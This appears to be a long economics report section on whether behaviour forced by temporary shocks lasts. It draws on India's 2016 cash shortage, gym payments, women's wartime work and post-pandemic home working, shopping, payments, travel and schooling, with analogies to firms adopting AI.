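On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that its two highest-denomination banknotes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86% of the value of currency in circulation. People could deposit the old notes, but banks had too few new ones to pay out, and currency in circulation fell by almost half that month. People could still spend the money in their accounts electronically. By February 2017, cash was widely available again.

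*Shocks and Technology Adoption* (Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti, 2023) studied shops that accepted payments through India's largest mobile wallet. A shopkeeper needed only a phone and a bank account to join, and small shops paid no fees. The number of transactions grew by more than 150% in the first week of the cash shortage, and use did not fall back when cash returned.

National figures cannot show that the shortage caused this, because the government was also encouraging electronic payments. The study therefore compared districts. New notes reached the public through currency chests, bank branches that distribute cash for the central bank. Cash was scarcer where the banks that ran these chests held a smaller share of local deposits. The comparison adjusted for factors such as population and access to cash machines. A district one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage had a 55%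 larger rise in the value of wallet payments and a 20% larger rise in the number of shops using the wallet. More and less exposed districts had followed similar trends before November, and the gap between them remained large through the spring of 2017.

The effort of setting up the wallet does not seem to fully explain why shopkeepers kept using it. Crouzet and colleagues show that this one-off effort would retain existing users but would not keep attracting new ones after cash returned. In the more exposed districts, new shops went on joining at a faster rate through the spring. Districts near cities where the wallet was already popular also responded more strongly, which a one-off setup effort would not produce. An extra 50 kilometres of distance from these cities reduced the rise in payments by about 19%. Other advantages of being near a big city seem unlikely to explain this pattern,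 because distance from these cities did not predict the spread of mobile phones or online loans.

Shopkeepers could also have learned about the wallet from one another, which would produce a similar pattern. But shops that had used the wallet before the shortage had little left to learn, yet their transactions doubled between October 2016 and May 2017. In a survey of about 430 Indians who had taken up electronic payments, 75% gave greater use by shops or customers as a reason, and 44% gave learning from friends and family. The survey is weak evidence because the respondents came from an online marketplace for small tasks, but both it and the earlier users' behaviour suggest that network effects mattered more than learning.

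A model fitted to the data gives rough estimates of these effects. If people had gained nothing from others' use, adoption would have been about 45% lower in the medium run, and falling. The model also suggests that a shortage half as severe at the start but fading half as fast would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left smaller differences between districts. This is because a short shock moves only the districts already close to the tipping point past it.

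A few months of pressure were enough to spread a free app, but apparently not bank cards. People who already had debit cards used them more, but the number of cards did not clearly jump. Crouzet and colleagues suggest that cost may be the reason, since shops need a terminal and must pay fees to accept cards.

The shortage may also have changed how much people spent. In *Digital Payments and Consumption*, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) compared shoppers who had relied on cash to different degrees. For every extra 10 percentage points of prior reliance on cash, the use of digital payments rose by 3.4 points and monthly spending by 3%. Spending stayed higher after cash returned, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to people noticing digital payments less. A practice adopted in an emergency can therefore have lasting side effects.

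### Paying people to go to the gym

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to visit a gym several times in one month, offering $100 for eight visits. In two studies, their attendance after the payments ended rose markedly compared with control groups. All of the gain came from people who had not been going regularly.

Models of habit and of learning from trial both predict this result, because people who already exercise regularly have little habit left to build and already know whether they like the gym. An interruption such as a long holiday could help separate the two explanations, because it should weaken people's habit without changing their opinion of the gym.

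Similar trials since then have had weaker results. Payments usually raised attendance while they lasted, but the effects afterwards tended to be modest and did not always appear. A month of paid repetition is therefore an unreliable way to create a habit that, unlike sticking with a better route to work, takes effort every time.

### Women's employment after the Second World War

The Second World War put pressure on American employers and workers for much longer. About 6.7 million additional women took jobs, raising the female labour force by almost half. Many worked in aircraft and munitions factories. Women's participation in the labour force fell almost to its pre-war level between autumn 1945 and spring 1946. It then grew for decades, and economists disagree about how much the war contributed to this growth.

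Work histories collected in 1951 suggest that the war contributed little to the later employment of married women. *Shocking Labor Supply* (Goldin and Olivetti, 2013) reports that women who had entered work during the war made up only 20% of employed married women aged 27 to 51. But the war might also have changed the later choices of women who stopped working in 1945 or had not worked during it.

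To look for such effects, Goldin and Olivetti compared states by the share of men who joined the armed forces, which ranged from 40% to 54%. They studied white married women who had been young during the war, and used similar women in 1940 to adjust for earlier differences between states. Among women who had finished high school and had no children during the war, those from a typical high-mobilisation state worked 2.9 weeks (about 28%) more in 1950 than those from a typical low-mobilisation state. In 1960 the difference was still 2.2 weeks for this group, and it was 2.9 weeks for women who had been raising children during the war. Less educated women showed no consistent effect.

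The type of job may explain the difference. In 1944, almost 80% of working women with a high school diploma had white-collar jobs, compared with 25% of those without one. Most of the others worked in factories, where women were often unwelcome after the war.

Rose (2018), in *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation*, casts doubt on the comparison between states with high and low mobilisation. Records covering more than four million women in war-related industries show that women's employment grew most where the government placed military contracts, and had little to do with how many local men had left for the forces. Something other than the draft may therefore explain why women later worked more in states with high mobilisation. The records cover office work less well than factory work, but women's placements into clerical and sales jobs also followed the contracts rather than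 the draft.

Rose also compared areas directly by how much women's employment grew during the war, and found that little of the surge remained by 1950. In areas where that growth was one standard deviation higher, women's labor force participation had risen only 0.3 percentage points more. Women had gained some jobs in heavy manufacturing, but losses in industries such as textiles partly offset those gains. A large lasting effect on women's employment overall therefore looks unlikely, although a lasting effect on educated women remains possible.

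War plants laid the women off, employers favoured returning veterans, and the remaining jobs paid less. Most of the women still wanted to work, and large numbers kept applying for jobs.

### From commuters to firms

The four cases differ in how long the push lasted and in who could undo the change.

| Case | Length of the push | Who could undo the change | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| London strike | Two days | Each commuter, at no cost | A new journey for about 3–5% of disrupted commuters, a week later |
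| Indian cash shortage | About three months | Each shop and customer, at almost no cost | All of the rise in wallet use, followed by more growth |
| Gym payments | One month | Each participant, at no cost | More visits by people who had rarely gone, but often little in later trials |
| US war production | About four years | Mainly employers | Little overall by 1950, perhaps more among educated women |

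The length of a temporary push is, by itself, a poor guide to how much change it leaves behind. The cash shortage left a great deal behind because digital wallets had gained users, which made them more useful by the time cash returned. The wartime push to employ women in factories lasted much longer, the longest of these cases, but left little behind. When peace came, war plants lost their main customer, and the men whom women had replaced wanted jobs again.

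The London and Indian studies are the most convincing about cause because they use comparison groups to remove changes that would have happened anyway. Without one, every commuter who happened to move house that month would have counted as a lasting effect of the London strike. But if the wallet became more useful all over India, the less exposed districts gained too, and the difference between districts understates the total effect. Effects are also easiest to isolate for small, frequent choices that leave electronic records, such as entering a station or paying a shopkeeper.

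A commuter can judge a new route in one morning and return to the old one the next day, but a firm that reorganises around AI can seldom judge or reverse the change so quickly. The London result therefore does not imply that 95% of firms would go back. The Indian result does not imply that firms would carry on either, because a company's internal AI system becomes little more useful when competitors use one too. No one in London or India had to dismiss staff, redesign jobs or risk losing a skill, so neither study can test the effects of high switching costs, complementary investment or skill erosion.

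The wartime factories are a closer parallel, although the evidence about them is less precise. They hired and trained millions of women over several years, but most of that change was reversed within months of the war's end. The women wanted to continue, but their employers made the decision. Whether a firm keeps an AI system may likewise depend less on how much the staff have come to like it than on what managers think of the alternative.

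## Working from home after the pandemic

Employers reversed most of the wartime rise in women's factory work, although most of the women wanted to stay. By contrast, the share of work done at home has changed little since 2023, even though many American employers have ordered staff back to the office.

### The record since 2019

Americans worked 7.2% of full paid days at home in 2019 and 61.5% in May 2020, according to Barrero and colleagues. The share fell to 28.1% by June 2023 and about 26% by July 2026. The figures from 2020 onward come from the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes (SWAA), which the same economists have run since May 2020. Monthly figures are noisy. In *Work from Home Rate* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2026), the share drops from 27.3% in December 2025 to 24.5% in January 2026, then rises to 26.9% by March.

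Yearly averages are steadier, and they show a slow decline among the people who work at home most. Barrero and colleagues report that people with a four-year degree worked 34.8% of their days at home in 2023 and 30.8% so far in 2026, while the share for people with no education beyond high school fell from 20.1% to 19.1%. Overall, working from home has declined by about 0.7 percentage points a year since mid-2023, and at that pace it would take almost 30 years to return to its 2019 level.

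Most people who still work at home do so for only part of the week. In the year to August 2026, 62% of full-time employees went to a workplace every day and 12% never did. The other 26% split the week between home and workplace, and they reported the most use of AI.

Estimates of how much people work from home differ between surveys. For the SWAA, market research firms send an online questionnaire each month to US residents aged 20 to 64 who earned at least $10,000 in the previous year. Respondents report whether they worked six or more hours on each day of the past week, and where. Barrero and colleagues discard the roughly 16% who answer too fast and weight the rest to match official figures on age, sex, education and earnings.

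Other surveys show much less home working. Decker's *How Many People Work From Home?* (2026) compares 28.7% in the SWAA and 29.1% in the Census Bureau's online Household Pulse Survey with 19.8% in the American Time Use Survey and 14.3% in the Current Population Survey. These gaps are too large to be due to chance. They arise partly because the surveys measure different things, since the lowest figure is a share of hours and the SWAA's is a share of full days. In *Measuring Work from Home* (2025), Buckman, Barrero and colleagues found that the gaps shrink greatly when the surveys' definitions, populations and question wording match. Their preferred estimate is that a quarter of paid workdays are worked from home, but they also run the SWAA, so they are not neutral judges of it.

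For persistence, the change since 2019 matters more than the level. The 2019 figure comes from time-use diaries, so the closest comparison is with later diaries, which put the lasting rise at about 13 percentage points instead of 19. With the more exact figures above, the persistence ratio would be about 23% instead of 35%. Working from home would still be almost three times as common as before the pandemic.

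Home working has also levelled off outside the United States. For *The Global Persistence of Work from Home*, Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2025) surveyed 16,422 full-time employees with degrees in 40 countries between November 2024 and February 2025. In the 22 countries with comparable earlier surveys, the average fell from 1.6 days a week at home in 2022 to 1.33 in 2023, and then only to 1.27 in the latest survey. Employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia typically worked 1.5 to 2 days a week at home, while those in several East Asian countries averaged well below one. The ranking of countries barely changed from year to year. Because these comparisons start in 2022, they show that home working has stopped falling quickly, but not how much of the original surge is left.

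### Learning as the explanation

Early in the pandemic, economists had several explanations for why home working would last. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in the January 2021 version of *Why Working From Home Will Stick*, surveyed 22,500 Americans and forecast that 22% of workdays would remain at home. They gave five reasons:

- Home working had gone better than most people expected.
- The average worker had spent more than 14 hours and about $600 on setting up at home, and firms had bought equipment too.
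- The stigma of "shirking from home" had faded.
- About 70% of respondents were reluctant to return to some crowded places, such as subways and lifts, even with a vaccine.
- Inventors had turned to tools for remote work. Aksoy et al. (2022) report that the share of US patent applications for such technology doubled.

A second version, *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, repeated the five reasons with more than 30,000 responses.

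In the current version of *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis use over 250,000 responses to estimate that the experimentation forced by the pandemic can account for over 90% of the lasting rise in working from home.

*The Big Shift in Working Arrangements* (Davis, 2025) explains the reasoning with a small example. Before the pandemic, everyone believes people are 10% less productive at home. Workers would give up 5% of their pay to work there, which is not enough to cover the loss, so nobody works from home. Then a lockdown sends everyone home, and half of them discover that the loss is only 2%. That half keeps working from home afterwards. If they had discovered a loss of 6%, they would have gone back, even though working from home had gone better than they expected.

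In this example, half the workforce becomes 2% less productive by working from home, so overall productivity falls by 1%. Home working still lasts, because workers value it at more than it costs. The fact that it lasts therefore does not show that people get more done at home.

Davis describes the full model as a much more elaborate version of this example, fitted to the survey answers. An earlier form appears in *Productivity and Welfare Implications of the Shift to WFH* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). Leaving out a correction for unpaid extra hours, a worker produces

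$$L = A\left[(1-\delta)h + B(\delta h)^{\alpha}\right]$$

Here $h$ is weekly hours, $\delta$ is the share of them worked at home, $A$ is the worker's general productivity, and $B$ measures how productive that worker is at home. Since $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each extra hour at home adds less than the one before. The firm moves hours home until the last one adds no more than an hour in the office would. Nobody can observe $B$ directly, but that rule makes it possible to calculate it from how much people actually work at home:

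$$B = \frac{(\delta h)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, a person who worked 16 hours a week at home would have a $B$ of 8, and one who never did would have a $B$ of zero. Workers choose their hours knowing what each arrangement pays and how much commuting it saves. Wages and prices then adjust until all these choices are consistent, which makes this an equilibrium model.

Estimating how much of the rise in working from home is due to experimentation requires comparing how much people work from home now with how much they would if they still held their pre-pandemic beliefs about it. Evidence about those beliefs comes from a survey that asked Americans how working from home had turned out compared with what they expected before COVID. Davis reports 30,750 responses from July 2020 to March 2021. The more pleasantly surprised people were, the more days at home their employers planned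 for them after the pandemic. The same pattern appeared in all 27 countries covered by a later survey.

The 90% figure depends on some debatable assumptions. One is that people in 2020 correctly remembered what they had expected in 2019. Another is that firms and workers have settled on the arrangement that suits them best. The model's evidence that home working is productive is that people do it, so the model can't show whether they do too much of it.

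More fundamentally, the survey question does not separate learning from investment. Someone who bought a good desk, mastered video calls and then found working from home more productive than expected would report a pleasant surprise, even though the desk and the practice caused part of it. "Can account for" also means only that experimentation is powerful enough to produce most of the rise, so other causes may also have mattered.

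Some results have also changed a great deal between versions. In 2023, Barrero and colleagues estimated that a return to 2019 arrangements would cut output per hour, counting commuting and grooming time, by 1.3%, and workers' welfare by 0.1% in their main specification. In the current version, the losses are 3.5% for output per hour, counting commuting time, and 2.6% for welfare. Both versions find losses, but the size evidently depends on the data and on modelling choices, so the 90% figure is best read as "most".

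Few firms had tried home working before the pandemic, which is odd if it suited so many people. Davis quotes James Gorman, then head of the bank Morgan Stanley, who said in 2020 that he would never have sent 90% of staff home as a test because the risk of being wrong was too great. A law firm that tried it alone in 2015 also could not have learned how well it would work with courts, clients and rival firms at home too.

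Firms may also have had good reasons to avoid remote work. *Working Remotely*, a study of a large American company's call centres before the pandemic, found that remote staff answered 11% fewer calls an hour than office staff, although the calls came at random from the same queue. Working at home might have slowed them down, or slower workers might have been more likely to take remote jobs. In the second case, a firm that was alone in offering remote work would have attracted slower workers, so it would have been right not to offer it. The pandemic would have removed that problem by sending everyone home, even if nobody learned anything new about remote work. The size of this effect outside call centres is unclear, but the survey question cannot rule it out as an alternative explanation to learning.

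### What longer lockdowns did in Australia

Australia's lockdowns differed in length between regions, so they can help show how much length mattered. The whole country locked down for about six weeks from March 2020. Local outbreaks then led to long further lockdowns in Victoria, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), while the other five states and territories had only short ones. *A new equilibrium* (Ketter, Morris and Yu, 2025) compares office workers in the two groups, using a national survey that interviews the same people every year and has asked about home working since 2002. The sample is about 10,000 people in large cities.

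From 2002 to 2019, people worked from home at nearly identical rates in the states that later had heavy lockdowns and in the other states. By 2021, home working had risen from 8% to 59% of working hours in the heavy-lockdown states, and from 9% to 23% in the others. After adjusting for occupation, industry, commuting time and other characteristics, Ketter and colleagues found a gap of 28 percentage points in 2020–21 and 10 points in 2022–23. The later gap equals half a day a week, or 43% of the level in the other states. About 36% of the initial gap therefore remained in 2022–23.

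How much of the change lasted also depended on the type of home working. For the share of people who did any work at home, 49% of the extra rise lasted, compared with 11% for the share who worked fully remotely.

Longer lockdowns left larger effects:

| | Extra days in lockdown | Extra share of hours at home, 2020–21 | Extra share, 2022–23 | Persistence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 46 | 11.2 points | 2.1 points (may be chance) | 19% |
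| New South Wales | 90 | 24.1 points | 8.9 points | 37% |
| Victoria | 206 | 34.9 points | 12.3 points | 35% |

Victoria spent 116 more days in lockdown than New South Wales, but the extra days added only 3.4 points to the lasting effect, and the share of the surge that lasted did not rise. The pressure from lockdowns seems to have had diminishing returns after the first few months.

Ketter and colleagues checked two other explanations. Melbourne's state shows a larger effect than Sydney's, even though Sydney has more office workers and more expensive offices. This counts against the idea that big cities with long commutes and expensive offices might have kept more home working anyway. Lasting fear of infection, one of the five reasons from 2021, is also unlikely to be the main cause. People in the heavily locked-down states did report more anxiety about COVID in 2022–23, but their general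 health was no worse and their spending on restaurant meals and transport had recovered.

The study also found signs that employers and workers had adjusted in ways that are hard to undo. Office vacancy rates in the centres of Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra rose to 3.5 times their earlier level. By early 2023, nearly a quarter of advertisements for office jobs in the heavily locked-down states offered working from home, compared with about 15% elsewhere. A gap of 6 to 8 percentage points remained at the end of 2024. Searches for office chairs and computer monitors jumped during each local lockdown. In 2022–23, office workers in the heavily locked-down states were 16% more likely than the comparison group to have moved house, and those who moved settled about 38 kilometres further from the city centre.

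### Learning, investment or both

Some of these investments are too small to explain much. The average American spent 14 hours and $600 setting up to work from home. At $30 an hour, that comes to about $1,000, or $100 a year at a 10% discount rate. Yet according to Davis, workers value the option of working from home two or three days a week at about 8% of their pay, or $4,800 a year on a $60,000 salary. A set-up cost that low could not have kept many people in the office in 2019 if they and their employers had known what working from home was worth.

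Giving up office space and moving house are much larger commitments, but their timing suggests that they resulted partly from a decision to keep working from home. In Australia, the extra house moves came after the lockdowns and were almost entirely among homeowners, who were unlikely to buy a house far from the city unless they already expected to keep working from home. Once they had moved, going back to the office every day became much harder. Learning may therefore have started the change, and investment may have made it harder to reverse.

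In the Australian states with little lockdown after the first six weeks, home working stayed near 23% of hours from 2020 to 2023, up from 9% in 2019. A short trial was apparently enough to produce a large, lasting rise, as learning from trial predicts. However, these states had no pandemic-free comparison group, and some of their employers may have followed policies set in Sydney or Melbourne. The further 10 percentage points in the heavily locked-down states are harder to attribute to simple learning, because everyone had already tried home working. Investment, habit or slower learning, for instance about how to train new staff remotely, may explain them. The study cannot show how much each contributed, because lockdowns changed all of them at once.

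So the evidence supports both explanations, though learning probably accounts for more of the total. It also suggests that the 90% estimate and the Australian results are compatible, since much of what is classed as experimentation in the estimate happened alongside the adjustments described in the Australian results.

### Orders to return to the office

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to end remote work and bring employees back full-time, but allowed agency heads to make exemptions. Many large companies have issued similar orders. National figures show little effect so far. Flex Index's *Mandates vs Reality* cites official data showing that 34.9% of American workers did at least some of their work at home in 2025, up from 33.4% in 2024. *Remote And Hybrid Work Aren't Going Anywhere, New Census Data Suggests* (Hill, 2026) reports Census data showing remote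 and hybrid work steady at about 22% of employment.

These totals are a weak test of the orders' effect. Federal civilian employees make up less than 2% of American workers, so even if they had all spent half their days at home and then stopped, the national rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the SWAA's usual month-to-month change. Orders could also reduce how many days people work from home without reducing how many people do so at all. The four-point fall among people with four-year degrees since 2023 is consistent with this, though the survey does not identify the cause.

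Employers often do little to enforce attendance. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*, analysed a Census Bureau survey of more than 150,000 firms from November 2024 to January 2025. About 70% of firms did not monitor whether staff met requirements to work on site, and 75% did not track how much they worked at home. An announced policy is therefore a poor measure of what people do. A firm that wants to avoid an argument with its best staff can keep a rule without checking whether they follow it.

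Even full attendance may not bring back the old way of working. *Remote Work from the Office* (Emanuel and Harrington, 2026) found that college-educated Americans spent roughly half of their in-office days entirely on video calls or working alone, mainly because their teammates worked in other places. Davis points out that if five colleagues each work from home on a different day of the week, only 20% of their workdays are at home, but they never have a meeting with everyone in the room. In March 2024, 40% of American work meetings included at least one remote participant. An office is worth less to each person when colleagues are elsewhere, and this network effect makes remote work more likely to last.

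### Why doubtful employers still allow it

Most firms do not share some executives' outspoken criticism of home working. In the Census survey, 7% of firms said that on-site work was more productive, 2% said that home working was, and the most common answer was that productivity was similar. These figures count firms, so a few very large and sceptical employers hardly affect them. Firms also expected home working to still average one day a week five years later. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home*, found an average of 1.4 home days a week under chief executives younger than 30 and 1.1 under those aged 60 or over.

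An employer who thinks home working reduces output may still gain from allowing it. Suppose a worker produces $1,000 a week in the office, is paid all of it, and would accept 5% less, or $950, to work at home. At home the worker produces $980. At a wage of $965, the employer makes $15 a week more than before, and the worker gets $15 more than the least they would accept. Few firms cut pay openly, but they can still gain by offering smaller rises or filling vacancies more easily.

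Employers that offer home working can also keep staff longer. *Working from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2022) describes a hybrid arrangement that cut resignations by 35%. An employer that ends home working while competitors still offer it risks losing the staff who value it most. AEI's *What We’re Learning About Work-from-Home and Productivity Growth* quotes Barrero, Bloom and Davis as finding that hybrid work improves recruitment and retention and has no apparent effect on productivity.

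The same three economists found that fully remote work is associated with 10% to 20% lower productivity than on-site work, according to Fortune's *WFH's staunchest proponents just dropped a bomb* (2023). It can still be profitable where it saves enough on office space and wages, but there is less margin if results fall short. That matches what happened in Australia, where employers kept hybrid work, which cost them little, and withdrew much of the fully remote work.

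Managers' doubts still have some effect. Americans who have worked at home want to do so about half a day a week more than they get to. But staff have bargaining power that the women leaving war plants in 1945 lacked, because enough other employers offer work from home. Using AI to draft or program could survive a manager's doubts in the same way, if employees value it and nobody checks. A customer-service system that only the company wanted has no employee demand to protect it.

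## Shopping, payments, travel and schooling after the pandemic

Home working lasted even though many managers had doubts about it. People who had enjoyed shopping online in 2020 didn't need a manager's approval to continue, yet within a few years Americans were doing roughly as much of their shopping online as the pre-pandemic trend predicted. Cash, public transport, business travel and schooling each took a different course.

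The figures below are for the United States, except those for business travel, which are global. The transport, business travel and school figures are rounded.

| | Before | Peak or trough | Latest | Back to its earlier level? | Back to its earlier trend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online share of retail sales | 11.2% (end of 2019) | 16.3% (spring 2020) | 17.1% (spring 2026) | No | Yes, or nearly |
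| Cash, share of all payments | 26% (2019) | 19% (2020) | 14% (2025) | No | No, about 6 points below |
| Public transport trips, 2019 = 100 | 100 | 20 (April 2020) | 78 (2024) | No | No |
| Business travel spending | $1.4 trillion (2019) | $0.7 trillion (2020) | $1.5 trillion (2024) | Only before inflation | No |
| Pupils taught fully online | Under 1% (2019) | Nearly all (spring 2020) | About 1% | Nearly | Nearly |
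| Pupils missing a tenth or more of school days | 15% (2018–19) | 28% (2021–22) | 23.5% (2023–24) | No | No, but falling |

### Online retail

Americans did 11.9% of their retail spending online in the first quarter of 2020 and 16.3% in the second, about six years ahead of the 2014–2019 trend. In FRED's series, the share then fell to 14.2% by the second quarter of 2022 and did not pass its 2020 peak until the third quarter of 2025. Since mid-2022 it has grown by about 0.18 percentage points a quarter, slightly slower than the 0.21 points of 2014–2019.

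In spring 2020, the online share of shopping was 5.1 percentage points above its 2014–2019 trend line. The trend line has since nearly caught up, with the gap narrowing to 1.3 points two years later and 0.8 points by mid-2026. Measured against the steeper trend line for 2018 and 2019 alone, the gap had closed by early 2025.

The remaining gap from the trend is somewhat uncertain, even with the latest figures. PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026) reports that nearly 18% of retail spending was online in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the apparent rise from 17.1% is probably due to a data revision that the Census Bureau had announced for that release. Online sales grew by 10.4% over the year and all retail sales by 5.6%, which implies that the online share was about 17% a year earlier, compared with 16.4% in the older series. That difference is nearly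 as large as the gap from the trend. If the revision also raised the figures for 2014–2019, the trend line would move too.

Individual shoppers show the same pattern. In *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19*, Berke, Calacci and colleagues (2025) used the Amazon purchase histories of 5,027 American volunteers to count the days each month on which each person bought something. In the first year of the pandemic, people bought on about 0.56 more days a month than the earlier trend predicted, but this excess had disappeared by 2022. Average spending, buying days and the number of different products still all rose by more than 85% between 2018 and 2022.

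To follow the same people throughout, Berke and colleagues kept only those who had bought from Amazon in both 2018 and 2022. This excludes anyone who first shopped there because of a lockdown, which is an important limitation because those people had the most to learn from being forced to try it.

Alcedo and colleagues compared countries using card payments, which also cover newcomers. Whether the online share of spending looked high or low sometimes depended on the baseline. In April 2023, Egypt's online share was 47% above its pre-pandemic level but 20 points below its extended pre-pandemic trend. Norway's was 6% below its pre-pandemic level but 29 points above its trend, which fell steeply. The points are measured on a scale where each country's pre-pandemic level is 100. Neither trend is very believable. Both extend two years of data, and they imply that in little more than three years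 Egypt's online share would have risen by two-thirds and Norway's would have fallen by a third. The average over all the countries is more trustworthy because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the official American figures agree with it.

The findings also depended on when spending was measured. *E-commerce During Covid* (Cavallo, Mishra and Spilimbergo, 2022), an earlier version of the same research, found that the overall surge was already fading but that the shift in retail and restaurants was lasting longer. The online share of spending at restaurants and bars had risen from 7.3% in 2019 to 32.6% at its peak, the largest jump of any broad sector. By April 2023, retail and restaurants had both fallen below their trends, although a few kinds of shop, such as chemists, clothing stores and sellers of electrical appliances, remained above theirs.

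Britain may have kept slightly more of its pandemic surge in online shopping. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) put the online share of retail sales in Great Britain at 29.4% in June 2026, the highest since April 2021, when shops were just reopening. The share was about a fifth in 2019 and had been growing by roughly one and a half percentage points a year. Continued growth at that rate would account for most of the rise since then.

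#### Why the surge faded

Confinement explains the surge in online shopping better than any change of taste. In the card data, online spending rose furthest above trend in months when people spent more time at home, and government payments to households strengthened the effect where restrictions were severe. People had money but could not visit the shops, and they went back once they could.

Alcedo and colleagues also looked for evidence of learning by calculating the share of active firms that had ever sold online and the share of active customers who had ever bought online. Both shares kept rising while online spending fell back towards its trend, which suggests that a lack of know-how had not kept many people from buying or selling online. The test is weak, because a measure of who has *ever* done something can hardly fall. But the conclusion fits the theory of learning from trial, since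 by 2020 most Americans had bought something online and had a fair idea of when they preferred a shop.

Chemists' sales seem to support the same theory. Chemists sold little online before the pandemic, so their customers had more to discover about buying that way, and their online share stayed high. But restaurants also started with few online sales, and their online share did not stay high. The difference may be that a repeat prescription is much the same however it arrives, while a meal at home is a poor replacement for an evening out. The card data cannot test this guess because they do not record what people bought.

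### Cash

The pandemic had a clearer lasting effect on how Americans pay. Each October the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, asks a sample of adults to record every payment they make over three days. Cash made up 26% of payments in 2019 and 19% in 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *2022 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2022). The share had previously been falling by about one point a year. At that pace it would have reached 20% in 2025. The actual figure was 14%, six points lower, which is the same gap as in 2020.

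Cash's falling share of payments exaggerates how much people have continued to abandon cash. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice reveals U.S. consumer trends* (2025) reports that Americans made seven cash payments a month in 2024, a number unchanged since 2020. The share kept falling because they made more payments of other kinds. In-person payments of under $25 allow a better comparison because their total barely changed. People made about 17 a month in 2025, much as they had in 2017–2019, but the number they made in cash had nearly halved (O'Brien and Phelps, *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, 2026). Cash use dropped once and then held steady. The Bank of Canada's *2024 Methods-of-Payment Survey Report* likewise found Canadian cash use unchanged since 2020.

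The pandemic seems to have made little difference to cash's eventual share of payments in Britain. That share fell from 48% in 2014 to 23% in 2019 and 9% in 2024, according to industry figures in The Independent. If it had kept shrinking by the same proportion every five years as it did between 2014 and 2019, it would have been 11% in 2024, close to the actual figure. A straight-line projection from the same two figures would fall below zero by 2024. The share slipped to 8% in 2025, according to STV News' *Cash expected to make up just 4% of payments by 2035*.

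The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that cash made up 79% of payments in euro area shops in 2016, 72% in 2019, 59% in 2022 and 52% in 2024. If the share had kept falling at its 2016–2019 pace, it would have been 65% in 2022 and 60% in 2024, so the gap from the trend grew from six points to eight after the emergency had ended. The European Central Bank, which runs the survey behind these figures, found that people still widely use cash for small amounts.

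If shops had begun to refuse cash, network effects could explain a growing gap, because each refusal makes carrying cash less useful. Customers who could still pay in cash, however, mostly chose not to. Acceptance fell during the pandemic, but 92% of euro-area firms with physical premises accepted cash in 2026, up from 90% in 2024, according to the Banque de France's *Cash remains most widely accepted payment method in euro area* (2026).

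The remaining explanations are habit and learning from trial. Most people already owned a card, so they could switch at no expense, and paying by card takes no more effort than counting coins. A few months of paying by card may have made it a habit, or people may have discovered that they preferred it. The payment surveys don't show which of these happened. They also don't show why people switched in 2020, though requests from shops and fear of handling notes are likely reasons.

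O'Brien and Phelps suggest that cash use may have reached a floor, since payments that people kept making in cash throughout a pandemic are unlikely to shift quickly to other methods afterwards. More than 90% of Americans have no plans to stop using cash. About 70% of in-person cash payments come from people who prefer another method, so cash often serves as a backup. Cash use could still fall as generations change, because people aged 18 to 24 make two cash payments a month, while those aged 55 and over make ten.

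### Public transport and business travel

Americans took about 9.9 billion trips by public transport in 2019 and about 7.7 billion in 2024. Ridership had already been falling before the pandemic, from roughly 10.7 billion trips in 2014, but if it had kept falling at that rate, it would still have been above nine billion in 2024. Unlike online retail, public transport has not returned to its pre-pandemic trend.

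Much of the loss in public transport use follows from home working. Salon, Conway and colleagues (2021), in *The potential stickiness of pandemic-induced behavior changes in the United States*, surveyed 7,613 adults between July and October 2020 and asked how they expected to live after the pandemic. Their answers implied nearly 40% fewer commuting trips by public transport. About half of that decline came from people who expected to commute less often, and another 40% of it came from people who expected to drive instead.

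These were intentions, so the split is only a guide to what happened later, but it suggests two mechanisms that may last for different lengths of time. Trips lost to home working will not return while people keep working at home. Commuters who bought a car have less reason to take the bus, even on days when they go to the office. Agencies that lose fares may also cut services and so lose more passengers, but how much this has contributed is uncertain.

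Business travel has probably not returned to its 2019 level. A trade body estimates that worldwide spending was slightly higher in 2024 than in 2019, but American consumer prices rose by more than a fifth over those years, so the spending bought perhaps 15% less travel. The shortfall from the pre-pandemic trend is larger still, because business travel had been growing. This is the least certain of the five cases because it relies on the trade body's estimates, which are in current dollars.

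Fear of flying cannot explain the fall in business travel spending, because US airports screened more passengers in 2024 than in 2019. A more plausible explanation is that travellers learned to do without some trips. More than 40% of the business travellers in the 2020 survey expected to fly less than before, and two-thirds of those gave reasons that Salon and colleagues judged likely to last, chiefly that they had found video calls could replace some trips. Among people cutting back on personal flights, worries about the pandemic itself accounted for nearly half of the reductions. Video calls also have a network effect, since a salesperson can skip a trip only if the client is willing to meet by video. But tighter travel budgets would produce the same fall in spending, and the totals do not separate trips replaced by video calls from trips cut to save money.

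### Schools

In spring 2020 almost every American school closed its building and taught remotely. By the 2021–22 school year almost all had returned to full-time teaching in person. Remote teaching has continued on a much smaller scale. Fully online schools have grown but still teach only about 1% of pupils, and some districts now hold lessons online on snow days.

Forcing people to try remote schooling made it less likely to last. Many parents and teachers disliked it once they had tried it, and test scores fell further in districts that stayed remote for longer. School authorities also decided when to return to classrooms, so a family that preferred lessons at home could not keep them without changing schools.

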